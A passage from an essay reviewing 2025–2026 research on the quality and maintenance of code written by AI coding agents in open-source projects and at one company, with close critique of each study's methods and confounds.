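Most of the experiments so far had a few dozen participants writing small programs. Public repositories hold hundreds of thousands of changes that agents made to real software, and researchers can follow each one after a project accepts it. They usually compare these changes with ones people made in the same projects. This comparison groups code by whether an agent or a person wrote it, but Sanfilippo's claim was largely about who read the code.

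### How researchers recognise an agent

Agents leave traces on GitHub that help identify their work. Devin opens pull requests from its own account, Claude Code adds a line that names Claude as co-author, and Codex begins its branch names with "codex/" (a branch is a separate line of work for a change). Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) relied on signs like these in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*. *Agentic Much?* (2026) lists 196 rules for detecting 63 agents from such traces.

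The rules rarely label a person's commit as an agent's. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) checked 500 commits that its rules had labelled as an agent's, and all 500 labels were right. That check can't show how many agent commits the rules missed, because every commit without a trace counted as "non-agent". Many projects also combine a pull request's commits into one when they merge it, and *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) warns that this may remove the co-author lines that identify an agent. Code that a programmer pastes from a chat window has no such line.

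In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) checked whether pull requests were correctly credited to agents or people. Of 325 merged pull requests credited to agents, about 6% were a person's work. Among those credited to people, an estimated 5.5% contained evidence that AI had written the code or the description. The 5.5% is a minimum because it counts only visible AI use.

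Most of the studies below draw on the same dataset, AIDev, which contains more than 900,000 pull requests by five agents from December 2024 to July 2025. They therefore share its labelling errors, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent samples. The agents they describe were also well over a year old by December 2026.

Researchers judge the code by what they can count from a project's history:

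| Measure | How researchers count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Fault-prone patterns | Search the added lines for risky constructions, such as a password written into the code | A match may be harmless |
| Complexity | Count branches and levels of nesting | A hard problem may need them |
| Later rewriting | Count later commits to a file, or time how long each line stays unchanged | People also rewrite good code to add features |
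| Reversals | Look for commits whose message describes undoing a change | Somebody may undo a change without mentioning it |
| Review effort | Count reviews, requests for changes and hours of waiting | Silent reading leaves no record |

### Five agents and a human baseline

In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by five agents with 4,027 by people, and followed the merged ones for 90 days. The agents' work came from 2,807 repositories, each with more than 100 GitHub stars.

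| Author | Pull requests | Median lines changed | Reversals within 90 days | Odds of reversal relative to people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 63 | 6.1% | 0.50 (0.44–0.57) |
| Devin | 4,827 | 61 | 14.5% | 1.31 (1.11–1.54) |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 76 | 12.5% | 1.10 (0.93–1.31) |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 96 | 11.4% | 1.00 (0.79–1.25) |
| Claude Code | 459 | 495 | 10.5% | 0.90 (0.60–1.36) |
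| People | 4,027 | 52 | 11.5% | – |

The gap between Codex and Devin is 8.4 percentage points. All five agents together have a rate of about 7.7%, which is 3.8 points below the human rate. The four agents other than Codex have a combined rate of about 13%, which is above the human rate. Any average across agents in this sample therefore mostly reflects Codex. Kraishan concludes that on several measures the choice of agent matters more than whether the author was an agent or a person.

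The rate of risky security patterns also varied by agent. At least one appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's, but the rate was 1.6% for Cursor and 9.5% for Claude Code. Claude Code's pull requests were about eight times as long as the other agents', so they had more lines that could contain a risky pattern. Its rate also comes from only about 23 pull requests.

Kraishan also compared the number of security patterns per line and called the difference between each agent and humans negligible. This was based on an effect size called Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random agent pull request scores higher than a random human one, minus the chance that it scores lower. Delta ranged from −0.03 for Cursor to +0.05 for Claude Code. But more than 95% of human pull requests had no pattern, so most pairs tie at zero and delta has to be small. Claude Code's delta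 was only +0.05 even though its share of pull requests with a risky pattern was twice the human share.

Claude Code typically nested its code four levels deep, compared with three for the other agents and for people. Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor commented their code, while the median change by Codex, Devin or a person had no comments.

Kraishan's measure of later rewriting favors longer pull requests, which nearly guarantees Claude Code the best score. It counts later commits to a pull request's most-changed file and divides by the number of lines in the whole pull request. If two pull requests each attract two later commits, one of 50 lines scores 4 per 100 lines and one of 500 lines scores 0.4. The median was 0.5 for Claude Code and 5.3 for people, roughly a tenfold gap, and Claude Code's pull requests were also roughly ten times as long. The difference in later commits was negligible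 without dividing by length.

The reversal rates have two weaknesses. First, Kraishan searched later commits to each pull request's most-changed file for messages about undoing something, but describes no check that those commits undid that pull request. In a busy file, the search could count a reversal of somebody else's work. Second, the human pull requests came from 810 repositories where agents also worked, but those repositories supplied only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests. The Codex rate is based on 17,756 pull requests, so at least 45% of them came from projects with no human pull requests in the comparison. Easier projects, as well as better code, may explain the Codex rate.

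The review figures cover only agents because the data didn't include reviews of people's work. Copilot's pull requests received the most human reviews, 3.6 on average. Claude Code's pull requests waited longest for a human review, with a median of 12.6 hours compared with one to four hours for the other agents, probably because the pull requests were so long.

Claude Code has the least data here, although JetBrains found it to be the most popular agent at work by 2026. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) reports that about 2.7 million GitHub commits carried Claude Code's address in October 2025. Many of these commits presumably never went through a pull request that AIDev could recognise.

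### Better code, newer code or neglected code?

In *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) sampled 508 files created by agents and 508 created by people in the same 100 repositories during the same period. They then collected the 3,238 later commits to those files up to January 2026. The agents were Copilot, Claude Code, Devin and Cursor. The researchers left out Codex because its commits don't carry its name.

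In the first month, the agents' files received about half as many commits as people's files. The gap narrowed from the fourth month, and over the whole period it was small, at 3.0 commits per file against 3.3. The kinds of commit differed more:

| Purpose of the later commit | Files created by agents | Files created by people |
|---|---|---|
| Add a feature | 336 (22%) | 256 (15%) |
| Fix a bug | 181 (12%) | 284 (17%) |
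| Change only documentation | 166 (11%) | 275 (16%) |
| All purposes | 1,543 | 1,695 |

The age of the files can't explain this, because both sets were equally new, but age does matter in other comparisons. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked lines in 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026 and found that 76% of agents' lines survived unchanged, compared with 66% of people's. But the agents' lines were younger on average, so they had less time to change. When the researchers adjusted for time, repository and file type, the apparent advantage disappeared, with later commits changing agents' lines at 1.11 times the human rate (95% interval 0.85 to 1.45).

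Neglect is a more serious possibility for the files Sawada and colleagues studied. The researchers suggest that developers may avoid code they find hard to understand, or that some of the files never run in a live product. But developers added features to agent-written files more often than to human-written ones, so the agent-written files as a group were not abandoned. The researchers say the extra features may mean that the first version left out requirements, though people also extend code because it's useful.

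The remaining explanations are that agents write better code or that they get easier work. Developers may keep agents away from critical files, as Sawada and colleagues acknowledge. *Will It Survive?* (2026) partly addresses this by comparing agent and human code from the same type of task in the same repository. Later commits changed lines written by the four agents other than Devin at 0.77 times the rate for human-written lines. But tasks of the same type can differ in difficulty, since a "bug fix" may correct a spelling mistake or take a week of investigation. To separate sound code from easy or unused code, researchers would need to know how heavily people use each file and how many faults those users report.

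People made 83% of the later commits to files that agents had created and 93% of the later commits to files that people had created. Since people did most of the later work on both, the 83% alone doesn't show that they were cleaning up after agents. Agents did a larger share of the work on files that agents had created. The 83% is also probably too high, because Sawada and colleagues recognised agents by account name. If a developer had Claude Code write a repair and committed it under her own name, they would have counted it as human maintenance.

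### When an agent builds on an agent's code

In these histories, agents and people worked on different tasks. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, removed that difference with a method called CodeThread. It turns an existing test problem for agents into a chain of two tasks:

1. The researchers take a real project as it stood before a programmer resolved some issue. They delete the contents of the functions that the issue concerns, leaving the functions' names and inputs.
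2. An agent receives a description of the missing code and writes it. The researchers keep its version only if it passes the project's existing tests and hasn't already resolved the later issue.
3. An agent tries to resolve the original issue, once starting from the agent's version and once from the human original. The same tests judge both attempts.

Any consistent difference in the last step should come from the code the agent inherited. The researchers used four models, which are now more than one generation old. This table gives the change in the share of issues resolved, in percentage points, when the agent built on an agent's code instead of a person's:

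| Test collection | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

The largest drop was from 45.2% to 32.0%. The Multilingual and FeatBench rows are very weak evidence on their own, because they cover so few shared tasks that a single task changes the result by 3.1 or 6.2 points. Across all runs, including tasks that only some models attempted, agents resolved about 53% of issues when starting from human code and 48% when starting from agent code.

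The two attempts had different outcomes in 454 cases, and the attempt that built on the human version did better in 64% of them. Some of these differences must be due to luck, since each agent had only one try and might have failed on a second try with the same code, but luck alone would have split the cases about evenly.

Patel and colleagues then tested whether differences between the agent's first version and the person's predicted which would win. They used four standard measures of code: the number of possible paths through a function, how deeply its conditions are nested, the number of operators and operands, and the number of statements. These differences barely predicted the winner, with odds ratios from 0.92 to 1.03, where 1 means no relationship.

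A better predictor was whether the agent had changed how a function checks its input or handles errors. Such a change raised the odds that only the human version would lead to success by a factor of 1.83 (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92). Suppose the web shop has a function that looks up a customer by email address and raises an error if the address is unknown. An agent rewrites it to return an empty result instead. The new function is just as short and simple, so the standard measures barely change, and it passes the existing tests. But if somebody later adds a feature that relies on the error, that feature fails.

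This explains only part of the gap. An LLM judged that such a change led directly to the failed test in about 21% of the cases it examined, and that about 74% of the failures had another cause. The human version also won more often when the agent's second change was longer on agent code than on human code, but the extra length may be a result of difficulty rather than its cause.

This study design also favors human code, because people developed the rest of the project around it and wrote the later tests with it in place. The empty result in the shop is a fault mainly because other code expects an error. CodeThread therefore measures both how easy code is to change and how well it fits an existing design.

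Nobody reviewed the agents' code between the two steps, so the result applies best to prompt-only programming. A reviewer might have noticed the changed error handling, but the experiment doesn't show how often. It also doesn't show how people would cope with the same code. Borg and colleagues found no clear difference when people extended AI-assisted programs, but hybrid programmers produced most of those programs.

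### More bug fixes, or fewer?

The studies disagree about whether agents' code needs more repair:

| Study | What the researchers counted | Agents' code compared with people's |
|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Apparent reversals within 90 days | Fewer for Codex, more for Devin, no clear difference for the others |
| Sawada and colleagues | Bug fixes as a share of later commits to new files | 12% against 17% |
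| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | Merged pull requests that introduced bugs, in Python projects | Similar or fewer, mostly without a significant difference |
| Xia and Miller | Rate at which bug fixes changed lines | 51% higher (6% to 116%) |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Merged pull requests that needed a fix within 30 days | 3.7% against 2.3% |

The last row comes from *Who Finishes the Job?* by Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026). They looked for later pull requests that repaired a specific earlier one, and used an LLM to check each candidate. Within the same repositories, the odds of a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents' work as for humans' (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). That is about 13 extra repairs per 1,000 merged changes.

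Different measures account for some of the conflict. Codex had the fewest reversals in Kraishan's study but the highest rate of follow-up repairs in this one, at 5.5%. Both results could be right, because people reverse changes they no longer want and repair those that are nearly right. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the original agent made 70% of the repairs to agents' work, which seems to contradict Sawada and colleagues' finding that people did 83% of maintenance. But Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted only quick repairs, while Sawada and colleagues counted every later commit, most of which were not bug fixes.

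It is harder to reconcile the findings on whether agents' or humans' code gets more bug fixes. Rahman and colleagues re-ran the designs of five studies on one set of 2,802 merged pull requests, and found that Xia and Miller's result depended on how fixes were identified. Agents' lines received fixes at 0.68 times the human rate when simple keyword rules identified them, and at 1.37 times when LLMs read the commits. Neither ratio differed significantly from 1. Keyword rules can count "fix code style" as a bug fix, and they agreed with human judgement much less often than the LLMs did. Xia and Miller's own classifier, which combined rules with an LLM, did far better than simple keywords when they checked it on 100 commits. The extra bug fixes they found may be real, but the evidence for them is fragile.

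Another problem with counting lines is that one person's decision can look like thousands of observations if researchers treat each line as separate evidence. A single commit can rewrite thousands of lines. In the data that Rahman and colleagues used, one pull request contained 42% of Devin's lines, and hardly any of the lines in it changed later. Rahman and colleagues tried 22 reasonable ways of comparing Devin's code with people's across repositories. When they treated lines as independent, 15 of these showed that Devin's code changed sooner. When they allowed for lines in the same repository changing together, only three did, no more than chance would produce.

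Their most stable result favours an agent, Copilot, whose lines were later changed at about 0.65 times the rate of human lines in the same repositories (95% interval 0.46 to 0.95). Projects varied enormously. In one, 17% of the agents' lines later changed, compared with 93% of people's. In another, 73% of the agents' lines changed, compared with 1% of people's. A team's own history is probably a better guide for that team than these averages.

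The security results conflict too. Xia and Miller found 1.14 times as many Semgrep warnings per line in agents' code as in human code, and 1.51 times as many serious ones, while Kraishan found risky patterns in fewer of the agents' pull requests than of the humans'. The two studies used different detectors, periods and units. Xia and Miller's per-line gap is much smaller than the fourfold gap between vibe-coded and human-only commits in SWE-chat, where bulk files probably distorted the rates.

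### What the author's name leaves out

A merged change by an agent may have had a careful reader or none. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61% of agents' pull requests. That figure covers every project in their sample, including many where reviews may be rare for everyone. In repositories that had pull requests from both agents and people, the picture changes:

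| Recorded review, same repositories | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 35% |
| By AI only | 41% | 35% |
| By a person, with or without AI | 30% | 31% |
| By a person, without AI | 6% | 17% |

People took part in reviewing about three in ten agent-written pull requests and a similar share of human-written ones. But about 26% of their comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failed check, compared with 2% of their comments on people's work. Even the remaining comments don't prove that anyone read the code, because Duma and colleagues counted a bare "looks good to me" as human review. Their count could also miss reviews, since a developer can read every line in her editor and merge the change without commenting.

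The human group is just as mixed. It contains code written without AI, code that people pasted from a chat after reading it, and agents' code that developers committed under their own names. Duma and colleagues had to remove 1,044 supposedly human pull requests that bots or agents had made. Unmarked AI code makes the two groups look more alike, as cheating in the no-AI group did in Shen and Tamkin's pilots. Later data are more relevant to current tools, but their human baseline is less reliable because this problem must have grown as agents spread.

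Xia and Miller come closest to testing whether reading the code helps. They compared projects by the share of all pull requests that people merged without a review. For each ten-percentage-point increase in that share, agents' lines changed about 6% faster relative to human lines, with a 95% interval from almost zero to about 12%. This would fit with reviewers catching poor agent code before it enters a project. But projects that skip reviews may also be younger or change direction more often, and the measure counts every later edit, not only repairs. The six project characteristics in the analysis together explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

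## Code quality after projects and firms adopt agents

Comparing agents' changes with people's can miss effects on the rest of a project. If agents triple the number of changes, reviewers may check all code less carefully, including code people wrote by hand. To measure these effects, researchers follow whole projects or companies from before they adopted AI tools until some months afterwards.

### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

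A plain before-and-after comparison would blame the tool for changes that were coming anyway, since most active projects grow and gather faults over time. Researchers therefore use a method called difference-in-differences, which takes the change in projects that adopted a tool and subtracts the change in similar projects that didn't. Suppose a static analysis tool gives these average numbers of warnings:

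| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that adopted an agent | 200 | 300 | +100 |
| Similar projects that did not | 200 | 230 | +30 |

The estimated effect is 100 − 30, or 70 extra warnings. By that estimate, the adopters would have reached 230 warnings without the agent, so their 300 is 30% more than expected. Researchers usually report the percentage because projects differ so much in size.

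The method assumes that without the agent, the adopters' warnings would have changed in the same way as the non-adopters', even if the two groups started at different levels. Nobody can observe whether this parallel-trends assumption holds. Researchers can check that the groups moved together before adoption, but that can't reveal a difference that begins at the same moment as adoption. For example, if a team installs an AI tool because it is about to build a large feature, its code and its warnings would have jumped that month even without the tool.

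### A burst of speed and a lasting rise in complexity

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 806 open-source projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. The researchers dated each adoption by the first Cursor settings file in the repository and selected 1,380 similar projects without one. They used SonarQube, a static analysis tool, to count warnings and score complexity, which rises when code is harder to follow.

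Projects added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month after adopting agents, but this increase disappeared after two months. Warnings rose by 30.3% on average and complexity by 41.6%, and both stayed high. Most of the extra warnings were about untidy code. In a sample without a comparison group, new warnings about naming rose from 12 to 33 per project per month, and new security warnings rose from 1.8 to 3.8.

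Both measures are totals for the whole project, so they tend to rise as a program grows. In a second analysis, which modelled the growth of the code more closely, He and colleagues found no significant effect on warnings and a 9% rise in complexity. The second model also controls for the previous month's complexity, so the 9% is not a corrected version of the 41.6%. But the second analysis suggests that Cursor users accumulated warnings mainly because they produced more code, not because each line was worse, though maintainers still have to look after all of that code.

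The estimates also depend on how the researchers work out what would have happened without Cursor. They tried three methods, and the intervals below follow from their standard errors:

| Method | Warnings (95% interval) | Complexity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Predict each adopter's path from all the data without Cursor (main result) | +30% (+18% to +44%) | +42% (+27% to +57%) |
| Fit one regression to all the data, including months after adoption | +18% (+9% to +29%) | +26% (+15% to +38%) |
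| Compare each month's adopters separately with projects yet to adopt | −10% (−30% to +14%) | −4% (−23% to +20%) |

All three methods show a rise in lines added, but the last one shows no loss of quality, and its intervals exclude the main results. The researchers prefer their main method partly because the last one splits adopters into small monthly groups, which makes its estimates noisy. But noise would widen the intervals, and these are narrow enough to rule out a 30% rise in warnings. The last method also adjusts only for what projects were like before adoption, which may explain some of the conflict. The researchers advise caution about the quality results, which people can easily leave out when they quote the 30% and 41% figures.

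Copeland's case against writing code by hand left open whether messy AI-written code slows later work. The Cursor study offers some evidence that it does. By its coefficients, a project whose complexity rose by 41.6% would add about 22% fewer lines the next month than it otherwise would. That slowdown matters, but it is too small to wipe out a threefold gain. According to He and colleagues, many developers probably also tried Cursor enthusiastically, became frustrated and used it less. In months when developers were still editing Cursor's settings, which suggests they were still using it, the speed gain persisted, and warnings and complexity rose by more than average.

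Developers on the comparison projects could have used chatbots or code completion without leaving any trace, so the study estimates the effect of adding Cursor to the way developers usually worked in 2024 and 2025, rather than the effect of using AI compared with not using it. Cursor's agent mode also became the default only in February 2025, after many of the projects that adopted Cursor had started using it.

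*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) repeated the analysis for 518 projects that had begun receiving pull requests from coding agents, mostly in the spring and summer of 2025. Where an agent was the first visible AI tool, complexity rose by 35%, warnings by 18% and commits by 36%. Where developers already used an AI editor, complexity rose by 43% but commits rose by only 3%, an increase that could be due to chance. These teams seem to have added complexity with hardly any lasting gain in speed. However, complexity in that group was already unusually high two months before the first agent pull request, so the parallel-trends assumption looks doubtful.

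### Do written instructions help?

Some teams may avoid the damage even if it shows up in the average. One easy precaution is to keep a file of lasting rules for the agent, as Anthropic recommends. A rule might forbid unexplained numbers in the code, or require the agent to run a style checker before it reports that it has finished.

Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, took 509 of the same 518 projects and checked which had stored instructions or settings for AI tools in their repositories by November 2025. They concentrated on projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool:

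| Change after adopting agents | No stored instructions | Stored instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | +53% | +27% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +24% | +14% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +15% | +14% |
| Commits | +38% | +28% |
| Lines added | +48% | +69% |

Projects with instructions had about half the rise in complexity while adding more code. If the instructions caused that, a few pages of text would be one of the best bargains in software. There are several reasons to doubt it:

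- **Timing.** Only 3.8% of the projects with instructions had stored them before the month they adopted agents. Some teams may have written rules in response to bad code, which would make instructions look less useful than they are. Others may have added them once the work was already going well.
- **The teams.** Projects with instructions were more popular and busier, with a median of 389 pull requests compared with 87. People who write rules for an agent may also test more and review more strictly.
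- **The models.** Teams that took the trouble to configure their tools may also have paid for better models, and the data don't record which models anyone used.

The gap could also be due to chance. Each group's rise in complexity is statistically significant, but the difference between the groups may not be. A rough calculation from the published standard errors, treating the groups as independent, gives p ≈ 0.18 for the gap in complexity and about 0.4 for the gap in warnings.

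Benchmark experiments are discouraging too. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites tests by Gloaguen and colleagues in which instruction files did not significantly increase the share of tasks that agents completed and raised the cost by over 20%. But those tests measured whether the agent succeeded, while a rule against unexplained numbers is meant to make code readable, so an instruction file could be worth having even if it doesn't improve the success rate. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues present their result as a hypothesis, which could be tested fairly easily by giving the same agent the same series of tasks with and without the rules and measuring the code.

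### A company that doubled its pull requests

Companies can make people keep using a tool, and they often review code more strictly than volunteer projects do. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the records of 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

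Hao He is the first author of both this company study and the Cursor study. Courtney Miller and Christian Kästner worked only on the Cursor study, while Yegor Denisov-Blanch, Pavel Azaletskiy and Sanmi Koyejo joined for the company study. Hao He, Shyam Agarwal and Bogdan Vasilescu worked on both, and also on the two studies of agents in open-source projects, so agreement among the four studies is weaker support than agreement among studies by separate teams.

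The company met its goal of doubling pull requests per active developer, but it took ten months. The monthly figure rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into more pieces.

By comparing developers who had started using AI with colleagues in the same month, the researchers linked a roughly 1.5-fold rise in output to each person's own use. The rest of the increase came in early 2026, when everyone's output rose, perhaps because of better models or AI reviewers, or something unrelated. Output rose only about 12% immediately after a developer started using AI. It rose further with heavier use, though productive people may also use AI more. Developers gained about 44% in repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.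 This fits METR's finding that AI slowed developers working on mature projects they knew well.

Reviewing didn't keep up with the growth in pull requests. The company's total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because it had more developers, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one review by a person | 89% | 68% |
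| A review with a written comment by a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

These shares understate the change because the number of pull requests also tripled. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026, and the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. People commented on more pull requests than before, about 65 instead of 39, but they still fell behind, as Sanfilippo said anyone reading thousands of lines a day would.

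The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. As with public repositories, the records can't show how much of the code people read before submitting or silently approving it.

AI reviewers took over much of the checking, but *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no evidence that they remove the difficulty of handling so many AI-written changes. Teams that are already overwhelmed may be more likely to adopt AI reviewers, which would make the reviewers look less helpful than they are.

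### What stayed flat, and what didn't

Despite this, the share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality at the company. The decline supports that reading, but reversals per developer still rose an estimated 1.4 times, while all pull requests rose 1.8 times.

Bug fixes grew faster than the total, at 2.6 times. Developers may have finally had time to fix old faults, or they may have been repairing new ones. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they had no records linking a fix to the change that caused the fault. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. But someone else might have fixed any fault in the change, or nobody might have noticed it yet.

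Filestage, a much smaller example, reports a similar result. In *Writing code by hand is over, forever*, Capella Sánchez (2026) says the company went from about 200 merged pull requests a month to 300 without an increase in bug reports. If bug reports are a fair measure of faults, each pull request now causes about a third fewer. Every change goes through automatic checks for style, types and duplicated code, and tests that run every line of the program. Capella Sánchez now considers it irresponsible to merge anything without an AI review, but hasn't decided whether the checks and the AI's approval should be enough on their own.

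This is one company's account, written by an enthusiast, and it has no comparison group. Both the agents and the checks improved over the same period, so either could explain why the number of bug reports stayed steady. It is still a useful counterexample to the idea that more AI-written code must quickly lead to more user complaints.

### More code, not many more releases

Developers can open more pull requests without finishing more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers as they adopted code completion, then agents that work alongside a programmer, then agents that work alone. They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because many programmers in the same period might have been using AI privately.

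Adding up the estimates for the three kinds of tool gives 180% more commits but only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that developers publish for others to use. The 180% is a sum of separate estimates (36%, 109% and 34%) from partly different people, so it doesn't describe any one group that moved through all three tools. The figures for agents that work alongside the programmer show where the gain fades:

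| Measure | Average increase, 21–30 weeks after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines changed | 741% |
| Files changed | 187% |
| Commits | 109% |
| Pull requests | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 26% |
| Releases | 20% |

Suppose a developer used to change 1,000 lines a week and publish ten releases a year. With these increases she would change about 8,400 lines a week and publish 12 releases a year, so each release would involve seven times as many changed lines. This illustration is rough because the release figure comes only from the minority of developers who had published a release shortly before adopting the tool. The percentages also give every developer equal weight, and commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers but by 62% among the most active quarter.

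Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to bottlenecks. People still have to review changes, combine them and decide when a product is ready, so faster coding soon leaves work waiting for them. The review queue at the company fits this explanation. Agents also write longer code for the same job, which would raise the line count without adding anything to release. If the extra lines stay in the program, Shore's warning about maintenance applies, because a team would have far more code to maintain for slightly more software.

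App stores show a similar pattern. Before agents became common, 30,000 to 50,000 new iPhone apps were released each month, and by April 2026 the number had risen to about 100,000. Yet each month's new apps together received no more ratings in their first three months than before, and the share with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79% to 86%. These figures are weak evidence of code quality, since an app may get few ratings because it is poor or because people have limited time to discover new apps.

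### Faults that nobody reports

Reversals and bug reports reveal faults that somebody notices soon, but they would miss much of what could go wrong with the web shop's password reset. Customers won't report that an old reset link still works, because honest customers have no reason to try one. They also won't complain that the agent built a second mailer, as long as both mailers send email. If the shop changes its email provider a year later, a programmer might update one mailer without knowing about the other, and the reset emails would stop. Customers would then report the bug, but it would look like a mistake in the change of provider.

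Slow decay of this kind would first make work take longer than it should. Researchers could detect it by timing similar changes to the same program over several years, or by asking new developers to make the same change to versions from before and after the team adopted agents. None of these studies did either. The Cursor study and the study of agents in open-source projects track effects for about six months after adoption, and the company's target was ten months old when its data ended.

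The good results from companies and the bad results from open-source projects may therefore both be right, because researchers measured different things. They measured complexity and warnings in the open-source projects, but not the faults that users met, whereas at the company they measured reversals and fixes, but not complexity. A program can become steadily harder to change without its users noticing. Complexity may also matter less if, as Fowler allows, stronger models can handle badly structured code.

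### Adoption is not a way of working

Like the comparisons of individual changes, these studies don't separate delegated code by whether people reviewed it. The rise in complexity could come entirely from careless users, in which case Sanfilippo's old method would avoid it, or it could equally come from careful users who approved longer code because it was correct.

The company's records come closest, since they show whether a person commented on each change, approved it without comment or never reviewed it. He and colleagues compared reversals of AI-written and other changes, but they did not compare reversals across these three levels of review. Such a comparison could still be misleading if reviewers comment only on the riskiest changes.

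Late in the study, the company began accepting some changes with an AI review and automatic approval. If it introduced this in some repositories before others, the same difference-in-differences method could estimate how faults and complexity change when people stop reviewing, using the repositories without automatic approval as the comparison.
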